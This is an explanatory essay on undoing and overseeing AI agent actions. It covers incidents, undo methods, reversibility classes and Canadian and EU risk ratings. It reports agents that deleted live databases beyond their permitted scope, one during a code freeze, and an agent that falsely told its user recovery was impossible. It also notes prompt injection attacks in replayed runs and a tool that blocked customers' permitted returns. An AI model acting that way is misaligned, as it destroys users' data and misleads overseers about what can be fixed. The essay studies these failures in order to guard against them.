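Replit's AI agent needed no approval to delete Jason Lemkin's production database. It could reach the live database while working on the app, and the code freeze was only an instruction to the model. Lemkin later complained that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

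The Replit user was apparently not watching when the agent deleted the database, because he wrote that it might have done so "between my last session and now". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he was still positive about Replit at the end of his eighth day with it and discovered the deletion on the ninth, so the error probably went unnoticed for less than a day.

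The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Anyone reviewing an agent's work afterwards needs records that the agent did not write.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning-only mode for the agent and separate live and development databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. Separating the databases is more reliable than asking for approval, because it does not depend on a tired user recognising the one dangerous command.

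### PocketOS, April 2026

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was supposed to be doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking first, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

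TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that deleted the storage volume holding the startup's live data. The agent was using an access token with broad permissions, which let it reach beyond the test environment. The cloud provider, Railway, allowed a single request to delete the volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

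Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of the deletion the next day, so he had noticed it within about a day. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes his account.

An approval request might have stopped the agent, but only if it had made the consequences clear. A request to delete a volume identified by a long number could easily have looked like part of the test. A request that read "This will delete the live customer database and all its backups" would have been much harder to approve by habit.

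### Does less supervision require more planning?

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching an agent's every step, checking still has to happen through arrangements set up beforehand, such as what the agent may touch, when it must stop and what it records. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. They don't want people to have to approve every action, since that leads to fatigue, but they argue that any checkpoint has to come before the consequence. For example, asking a customer to confirm a flight is useless once the agent has bought it.

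In an audit of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use and 37 clearly described its logs or monitoring, but only six clearly explained where a checkpoint came before a consequential action. The sample was not representative, one person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls they do not publish. The audit therefore shows a gap in what outsiders can learn. It did not test whether more planning prevents harm.

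The two deletions support the argument better. In both cases, someone could have prevented the deletion by limiting the agent's access in advance, but a person watching the screen would have had little chance to react.

Users may not do this planning. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and tended to approve actions less carefully. Yan's participants were explicitly invited to decide in advance, but they mostly chose to postpone the decision. Even users who do plan cannot write a rule for every danger.

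This suggests that the companies that make agents and run databases should do most of the technical planning, through defaults such as separate test data and limited access. The user can then focus on questions that no one else can answer. A hotel owner can't be expected to know which token gives access to the live database, but does know that a mother and daughter share an address. The agent should wait for the owner to confirm whether the two are different people before it deletes anyone's record.

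## Undoing what an AI agent has done

If the hotel owner's agent merges a mother's and daughter's records by mistake, the owner may be able to separate them afterwards. That depends largely on what somebody set up before the agent started.

### What a complete undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state; the agent's user can restore it without help, using the access they already have; and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

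A log entry that reads "deleted guest record 4127" doesn't contain enough information to undo the deletion, because it leaves out the guest's name and bookings. Even if the log contains the whole record, an owner can't restore it without permission to write to the database.

The third condition gets harder to meet as time passes. If the receptionist has already given the daughter's room to somebody else when she arrives, restoring her record won't give her a room. As Vanlightly argues in *Remediation*, even an agent that only gathers information can do this kind of damage, because people and other programs may act on its mistakes. In that case, there is no altered file to restore.

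### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if somebody can fully restore the earlier state. Editing a file under version control usually qualifies, because the software keeps earlier versions. Charging a customer's card is compensable, because a refund returns the money but not any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. Emailing guests' passport numbers to a stranger is irreversible.

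The name of the tool is a poor guide to an action's class, because much depends on the arguments, the details the agent supplies when it uses the tool. An agent uses the same tool to send an email with the wrong check-in time, which needs only a correction, and an email with passport numbers, which can't be repaired. This may explain why researchers classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists a sent email as compensable, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat anything deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible.

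Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the setting as on the action itself. A deleted file can be restored only if another copy exists. The command that deleted PocketOS's data, quoted in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, would have been harmless if it had targeted an empty test volume.

How easily a mistake can be undone also depends on whom the agent works for. A hotel's agent that charges a guest twice can probably issue the refund itself, but a guest's agent that books the wrong hotel has to ask for the money back, and the hotel may refuse.

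### Five methods

The simplest way to undo an agent's work is to restore a snapshot, a full copy of the earlier state. For example, the owner of a guest list copies it at 2:00, the agent edits the list until 2:30, and the owner restores the copy if the result is wrong. The owner has to make the copy before the agent starts, because an agent can do damage before anyone has time to make one. Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

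A snapshot from 2:00 doesn't include a booking that a guest made at 2:10. A transaction log can fill the gap because it records every change to the database in order. Staff load the last snapshot and replay the changes up to the moment before the mistake. Replit's *Data recovery* describes such a service for live databases. One of the company's plans keeps seven days of history, so a user who discovers an error on the eighth day can't undo it this way.

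An undo stack is a list of the agent's actions, each with the information needed to reverse it. The software reverses the latest action first and works backwards. Suppose the agent moved a daughter's booking to her mother's record and then deleted the daughter's record. The software has to recreate the daughter's record before it can move the booking back.

Delayed sending holds an action in a queue for a while so that it can still be cancelled. How long the hold needs to be depends on how often someone checks the queue. If a mail program holds the agent's emails for one hour and the owner checks the queue every four hours, the owner will see only about a quarter of the mistaken emails before they go out. A four-hour hold would give the owner a chance to see all of them, but guests would wait four hours for a booking confirmation. Long holds work much better for deletions, because few people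 need a deletion urgently.

If none of these is possible, the remaining method is a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. It leaves some of the harm in place and often takes money or effort.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, an early proposal to rely on these methods, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that would produce it, so the agent should act first and a person should check afterwards. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

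The GoEX software lets the user keep or undo what an AI agent has done. For a database, it can hold the change in an unfinished transaction until the user decides. This guarantees a clean undo, but other users may have to wait. GoEX can instead have the language model write a second command to reverse the first. This is faster but may not work, so GoEX tests both commands on a small imitation of the database. For files, GoEX uses the version-control program Git and confines the agent to one folder.

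For online services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and the calls that reverse them. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say this approach allows the model "to be wrong at most once". One mistake may be acceptable with a chat message but not with a company's only customer database. In such cases, developers can restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

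GoEX cannot recall a sent email, so it falls back on limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. Although GoEX is a proposal for checking an agent's actions afterwards, it still depends on some limits set beforehand. Patil and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how often it succeeds in undoing an action.

### Undo as part of the work

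Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS records the state of the service. One agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS scores the service's health by counting alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines, and keeps the repair if the score is no worse than before. Otherwise, another agent undoes the commands, starting with the most recent.

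STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, if an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undoing the failed ones | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure first | 9 | 812 seconds |

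The test covered only thirteen problems, but the pattern is plausible. A failed repair often leaves the service in a worse state, so on the next attempt the agent has to fix that damage as well as the original fault. Undo therefore not only limited the harm the agents did but also helped them finish the job.

The guarantee that a repair never makes things worse rests on the strong assumptions that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent changes the service at the same time. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects outside systems. The score also measures only the health of the service, so a repair that corrupted customers' orders without setting off an alert could pass.

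### Looking for an undo before acting

An agent could also check whether a change can be undone before making it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POLAR*, using a hand-written map of which tools reverse which others. Before each change, POLAR searches for a series of steps that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.7, the series scores 0.7, and POLAR blocks the change because the minimum is 0.8.

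The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It helped four of the six models with the airline tasks but made most of the shop results worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, the average shop score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have asked for. When an action is hard to undo, asking the customer to confirm it is better than refusing it for that reason alone.

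The gains may have little to do with being able to undo actions. On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that could find almost no reverse steps and so blocked nearly every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Some weak models may do better just because software stops them from changing much. POLAR also never carries out the reverse steps it finds, so the experiment didn't test whether they work.

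### The agent's memory and the outside world

Zhai and colleagues explain why a more capable model cannot solve the problem by itself. They separate an agent's internal state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the state of the world. Software can always return the internal state to an earlier point by deleting the later part of the context, but this does not undo what the agent has done in the world. If an agent has emailed 340 guests, for example, they still have the emails after its record of sending them is deleted.

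They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. From these they define a reversibility ratio for a task:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or are fully reversible ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose an agent has ten tools: six only read data, two make reversible edits, one sends email and one makes payments. Eight of the ten do nothing irreversible, so the ratio is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues argue that tasks with a low ratio are harder to change halfway through, whichever model does the work. The remedy is to give the agent different tools or to leave the irreversible steps until last.

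The paper also proposes a rule for when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, repairs what it can and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), and the agent discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions instead of 11.4.

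The ratio is a crude measure because it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them or how much harm they can do. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that can empty the company's bank account scores 0.95. Zhai and colleagues infer that in n steps an agent will take, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that cause unavoidable losses. That is true only if risky tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as of its tools.

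They also class reading as harmless, but reading may do harm if the agent can later send what it has read to someone else.

### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi account for this problem by splitting compensable actions into easy and hard cases and suggesting how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | Example at the hotel | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Look up a booking | Act without asking |
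| R1, restorable | Edit a private note after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | Take a deposit that the hotel can refund at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Change a receptionist's access to the booking system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Send guests' passport numbers to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

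Once an agent has read any data, the software treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

One study labelled 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called MCP. Of the 203 tools that change something, it labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable.

Many tools come with labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare 481 of these labels with their own and found 118 disagreements. In 61 cases, the disagreement would change whether the agent had to ask first. Under the makers' labels, the agent would skip 20 approvals that the researchers' labels required and request 41 that they did not. The labels differ partly because the makers' have no equivalent of "compensable".

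### What the replay found

The researchers then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the runs included prompt injection attacks, which succeeded in 47 runs. The researchers could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of those.

| | Ask before any change | Rules based on the five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack actions that would have needed approval | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
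| Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

Catching 11 more attacks took only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible way to send data out. That is reasonable, because an agent can put a stolen password in the web address it requests. If fetching a page counts as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught falls back to 18. Anyone could add a warning about web addresses to the simple rule without adopting five classes.

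The researchers also left out the 18 successful attacks they couldn't link to an action, so the rules might have missed some of those. A request for approval stops an attack only if the user refuses it, and tired users often don't. The classes also didn't reduce the number of requests, as both rules produced about 1.6 per harmless run.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with help from AI, and their check on the labels was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. For 139 of these, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. The two researchers acknowledge that a co-author who approves an AI's suggestions cannot provide independent confirmation.

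Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels. This overstates the disagreement, because the sample deliberately included many tools from the rarer classes. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the 536 tools, the match would be about 74%. More worryingly, the review put 30 of the 31 tools labelled restorable in a more cautious class. An agent would use tools labelled restorable without asking, on the assumption that the user could undo the result.

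### When the undo destroys something else

The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers carried out each undo and compared the state before and after.

| Agent's action | What happened next | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Nothing | Put back the saved copy | File restored exactly |
| Edited a file | A later edit to another paragraph | Put back the saved copy | Later edit lost |
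| Edited a file | A later edit to another paragraph | Merge the versions | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Created a database table | Somebody added a row | Delete the table | New row lost |
| Saved changes in Git during an unfinished merge | Nothing | Git's usual undo | Files restored, record of the merge lost |
| Closed a browser tab with unsaved plain text | Nothing | Reopen the tab | Text restored in Chromium and Firefox, lost in Safari |

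In the database case, the database looked exactly the same after the undo as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the undo had worked. A test of an undo therefore has to check both that it removed the mistake and that it kept everybody else's later work.

Merging worked because the software compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's change. When a later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo that stops at such conflicts is slower but much safer than one that always finishes.

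One database tool made its changes final before it returned a result, so a later cancel command could not undo them. Saving the old values beforehand solved this.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims and used small artificial files, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. The later edits came after the agent had finished. People who keep working during the undo could cause further problems.

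### What people recovered after real deletions

In several well-known incidents, the victims got their data back. The Replit agent had told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he found that "the rollback did work", according to a post quoted by the AI Incident Database. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up.

PocketOS apparently recovered all its data, according to Tom's Hardware, but the recovery failed the second of the three conditions. The company could not restore the data itself and depended on Railway, which at first seemed unable to help. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the agent's request went through the API, which had no delay.

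In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's forum, another customer describes asking an agent to set up a new program alongside a live application. The agent mistakenly connected the program to the live database and overwrote the data. The customer was on a cheap plan without backups, and Railway sent an automated reply that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions". Re-entering the data by hand would take many hours or even days.

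In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. An agent also reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. Months of work were lost and the show could not air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

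In these cases, similar mistakes had very different consequences depending on the backups and on whether the provider was willing to help. The cases can't be used to estimate how often recovery succeeds, because people who quickly restore a folder from a backup, or who lose only a few files, rarely make the news.

### Whether undo can replace approval

There is a strong case for replacing approval with undo when an agent edits private files and the software saves every version. The user avoids hundreds of interruptions and can judge the finished work. Reversible actions like these may make up most of what agents do. Very few of the agent actions that Anthropic examined were irreversible, even though Waghmare and Sufi classed about a fifth of their 536 tools as irreversible. Agents presumably use the reversible tools far more often.

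Restoring a system from a snapshot can't undo the disclosure of a secret, because copying information leaves the original unchanged. Suppose a hotel's agent pastes the password for the payment system into a public support forum. The owner can delete the post and change the password, which prevents further misuse but doesn't recover money that somebody has already taken. If the agent pastes the guests' home addresses instead, the owner can delete the post but can't change the addresses.

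Publishing a false message causes a similar problem. If the agent announces that the hotel will close next month, the owner can delete the announcement an hour later, but some readers will already have booked elsewhere. If 500 people read it and a correction reaches 300 of them, the other 200 still think the hotel is closing. Restoring a post after an election, or cancelling a trade that somebody has already relied on, likewise corrects the official record without undoing the consequences.

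Holding every outgoing message for an hour, as a supporter of undo might suggest, is still a form of prior approval, because it helps only if somebody reads the messages before they take effect. It is, however, more convenient than an approval request that stops the agent's work.

Undoing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it in time. A deleted database is obvious within a day or so, but if an agent wrongly merges a daughter's guest record with her parent's, the mistake might go unnoticed until she arrives three months later. A system with seven days of history would have lost the original record long before then. A fixed recovery period works worst for small mistakes like this. A booking system could avoid the problem by keeping each deleted or merged record until after the guest's last planned stay.

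## How risk ratings count timing and reversibility

Although a hotel may be able to restore a wrongly merged guest record easily, the mistake can still last three months if nobody notices it. Official methods for rating AI risk in the EU, Canada and Singapore all include reversibility but largely leave out how quickly a system acts and how long a correction takes.

### The EU's criterion

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a list of high-risk uses. *Article 7*, which takes effect in December 2027, lets the European Commission add a use to that list if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it.

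The criterion has an exception for outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, which "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". This prevents a company from arguing that an apology reverses a wrongful arrest. But the Commission only considers uses that threaten one of those three things, so the criterion will produce much the same result nearly every time. For example, a mistaken five-minute stop and five months in jail would both count as hard to reverse.

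The article has no criterion for time to action or time to correction. The closest criterion is how autonomously a system acts and how far a person can override it, which doesn't distinguish between having two seconds to intervene and having two days. The article also gives no scores or weights.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, includes the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors for judging risk. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions. The reversibility factor covers whether someone can undo an action, but not how long undoing it would take.

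### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage score determines the system's impact level. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level.

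| Level | Score | Typical impacts | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

The last two columns come from the directive as it stood before the government amended it in June 2025. The amount of human involvement still depends on the level.

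Departments choose one of four answers on how reversible a system's impacts are, from "Reversible" to "Irreversible". They also choose one of four on how long the impacts could last, from brief to perpetual. In completed assessments, the mildest answer to each question adds 1 point to the score. If the most serious answer adds 4, the two questions together make up less than 5% of the maximum score. Connecting a system to other IT systems added 4 points in those assessments.

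Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how little answers about reversibility and duration can affect a risk rating. The department used a model to sort a backlog of unemployment benefit claims that might need recalculating, so that it could close those with no expected change. It rated the impacts as reversible and brief, and the system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. If the department had rated the impacts as irreversible and perpetual and changed nothing else, the score would have risen to about 36, which is 21% of the current maximum and still in Level I.

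The "brief" rating is also doubtful. The department says the worst case is closing the claim of somebody who is owed more money. Officers make random checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but people who don't know they are underpaid have little reason to ask. The department says the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If this means that 90% of the claims it closes are unchanged, 10,000 of every 100,000 closures would be mistakes. If it means that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the number of wrong closures can't be worked out from that figure.

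Canada's immigration department (IRCC) rated the impacts of work permit decisions as reversible partly because refused applicants have 90 days to reapply, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). But a successful second application doesn't restore wages lost in the meantime, so the applicant can at best be compensated for the refusal. A much better safeguard than the chance to reapply is that the software can only find applicants eligible, not refuse them, and officers make the final decisions.

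A third assessment, PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, covers an AI assistant for staff who handle public servants' pay. The department rated the impacts as brief because staff can amend an incorrect payment. But it built the assistant for pay cases that had been open for more than a year. If a new error joined the same backlog, it might not be corrected quickly.

### Rating a fraud detector in two versions

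Suppose a Canadian agency pays benefits into online accounts and uses software to find accounts that thieves have taken over. One version freezes a suspicious account within seconds. The other queues it for an analyst, who decides whether to freeze it. Both versions need an assessment, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer.

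| Answer | Freezes at once | Queues for an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Type of automation | Full: 4 | Partial: 2 |
| Needs judgement or discretion | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 |
| Reversibility | Likely reversible: 2 | Likely reversible: 2 |
| Duration | Months: 2 | Months: 2 |
| Effect on economic interests | Moderate: 2 | Moderate: 2 |
| All other risk answers (invented) | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 80 | 78 |
| Share of 169 points | 47% | 46% |
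| Level | II | II |

The individual points are based on assessments from an earlier version of the tool, so the percentages are approximate. The 4 points for full automation are an assumption. They are probably not too low, since an older form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 3 points to a system that replaced a human decision.

Only the type of automation changes between the two versions. The answers on reversibility and duration stay the same because they describe the effect on the person whose account is frozen, whoever froze it. Both versions are rated Level II, so the agency could choose the instant one and have no analyst.

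The two points matter only near a boundary between levels. If the other answers totaled 72 points, the instant version would score 51% and the queued version 50%. The instant version would then be in Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

Safeguards can change the rating by more. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, as PSPC did when its score fell from 54 to 46. If a system has 90 risk points, earning the last mitigation point needed for this deduction would lower its score from 53% to 45% and move it from Level III to Level II. Training staff about automation bias counts as mitigation, whether or not they have time to apply the training.

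Now suppose the software flags 600 accounts a day, 10% of them wrongly, and a careful check takes 10 minutes. With that much time per case, analysts catch two-thirds of the wrong flags. The agency needs 13 analysts working eight hours a day to check them all, but it has only 10, who can check 480 cases a day.

| | Freezes at once | Queue with 13 analysts | Queue with 10 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
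| Wrong freezes a day | 60 | 20 | 16 |
| Wait before a freeze, after 30 working days | Seconds | Hours | 7.5 working days |
| Canadian score | 47% | 46% | 46% |

The risk score is the same in every scenario, although the errors and delays differ. The understaffed queue has the fewest wrong freezes because the analysts get through fewer cases, but thieves have more than a week to empty the accounts. If managers then cut each check to eight minutes, the queue stops growing, but the analysts will probably miss more errors.

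The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a box to tick if there is a "clear time frame or service standards for timeliness", and space to describe current performance against such standards. A department can therefore report a long queue, but the questionnaire's four-option questions on impact don't require it to distinguish a delay of an hour from one of a week.

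### What shadow running can show

An agency can learn much of this before it freezes any accounts through shadow running, in which a system receives live data and produces outputs that have no effect. The fraud detector would record which accounts it would have frozen, and staff would later check which of those accounts thieves had taken over.

A month-long shadow run would show how many cases reach the queue each day and how the software performs when a data feed fails. The agency could also see what happens to accounts that the software would have frozen. This is harder to measure once freezes take effect, because a freeze may prevent the theft that would have shown it was justified, so a correct freeze may look like an error.

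Shadow running can also reveal that a model is less accurate on live data than on stored data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop an infection. The model's ranking of patients by risk scored 0.778 on stored records from 2019–20, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.767 on live data from 26,864 hospital stays over the following year, a difference that could be due to chance.

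However, the model's probabilities got clearly worse, as their average squared error rose about 16%, from 0.163 to 0.189. The researchers traced the gap mainly to differences in how the live system obtained and processed its data, not to changes in the patients or their care. Less accurate probabilities could cause a system that acts above a fixed threshold to act too often or too rarely, even if it still ranks cases well.

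A shadow run cannot show how people respond to outputs they never see. If the live detector freezes accounts after transfers of more than $900, thieves may learn to take $850 at a time. Honest clients may also split their payments, and those whose accounts are frozen will phone the staff who are supposed to be clearing the queue. Analysts may check less carefully after seeing the software get 50 cases right.

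In markets, the reaction that a shadow run misses can be the main danger. A shadow run of Knight Capital's faulty router could have revealed millions of unwanted orders, but not how far they would move prices. A small live trial with a strict limit would reveal some of these reactions, though thieves have less reason to adapt to a fraud detection trial that covers 1% of accounts.

The Canadian directive excludes systems in test environments. This exclusion probably covers a true shadow run, but not one in which staff start acting on the outputs. An officer who sees a likely theft on the screen will find it hard to ignore, and if the officer freezes the account, the test becomes live use.

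### How a rating goes out of date

Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests reviewing them more often when volumes are high, many people are affected or conditions change quickly.

A move from retrospective to live use should trigger an updated assessment. Suppose the agency first ran its fraud detector on last month's payments and had analysts write to the account holders, then connected the same model to live payments and let it freeze accounts. This changes what the system does, but under the points above the new assessment would add only about one percentage point. The old accuracy tests may also no longer apply, because last month's records include corrections that had not arrived when the payments were made.

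A review that has become a formality is easier to overlook, because the software has not changed. The assessment still describes an analyst who makes the final decision, even if that analyst now approves each case in 15 seconds. A record of how often analysts overrule the software helps, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to keep one. As with approval requests from AI agents, a low overrule rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the agency should also plant a few wrong cases and count how many the analysts catch.

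Growth in volume can make a review superficial without anybody deciding to weaken it. Ten analysts with a combined 4,800 minutes a day can spend 10 minutes per case on 480 cases, but only two minutes per case on 2,400. The Canadian questionnaire covers the proportion of clients affected, not the number, so the answer for a system that handles every claim is the same at any volume. Volume can grow very fast, as it did when Canada's benefit recalculations rose from about 300,000 a year to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

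An outdated rating also leads to the wrong amount of oversight. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in its checklist on human intervention that oversight be proportionate to risk, with "formalised, robust, and fail-safe" processes where the risk is high. An institution that follows this advice with a two-year-old rating may be setting its oversight for a system that has since changed.

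### What an assessor should record

The harm formula and the time condition for interventions suggest what to measure. For each system, an assessor should record:

- the number of outputs that take effect on an average day and on the busiest day
- the share of them that are wrong, and the size of the sample behind that figure
- the time to action, including the shortest
- the time reviewers have for each case, compared with the time a careful check needs
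- the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch
- the time to correction, both typical and for the slowest tenth of cases, and how people discover the errors
- the harm an error does each hour, and the harm that remains after a prompt correction
- the harm caused by delaying a correct output.

For the fraud detector, the fourth item would show on the first day that the queue is understaffed. The agency could also set triggers for a new assessment in advance, such as the average check falling below eight minutes or the queue exceeding two days.

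Critics object that scoring timing and reversibility makes guesses look like measurements. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that wrong or misread scores can themselves create risks, especially where guidance and documentation are poor. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* makes the related point that the "impacts" in an assessment are imperfect proxies for harms.

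The objection is strongest against adding the answers together. An irreversible impact that scores 4 is not four times as bad as a reversible one that scores 1, and harmless answers to other questions can offset it in the total. The objection is weaker against the separate quantities. Somebody can check a measurement such as "Analysts spend a median of 90 seconds on each case", but the harm per hour will often be a guess and should appear as a range. Correction times also leave out errors that nobody has found. An agency could set minimum conditions instead of adding up the answers. For example, it could prohibit any system from taking an irreversible action without review, however low its other risks.

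Assessors should also be free to write "unknown". Under the Canadian instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer selects the option with the lowest score. An agency that has never measured how long its wrongful freezes last would therefore rate them as brief.
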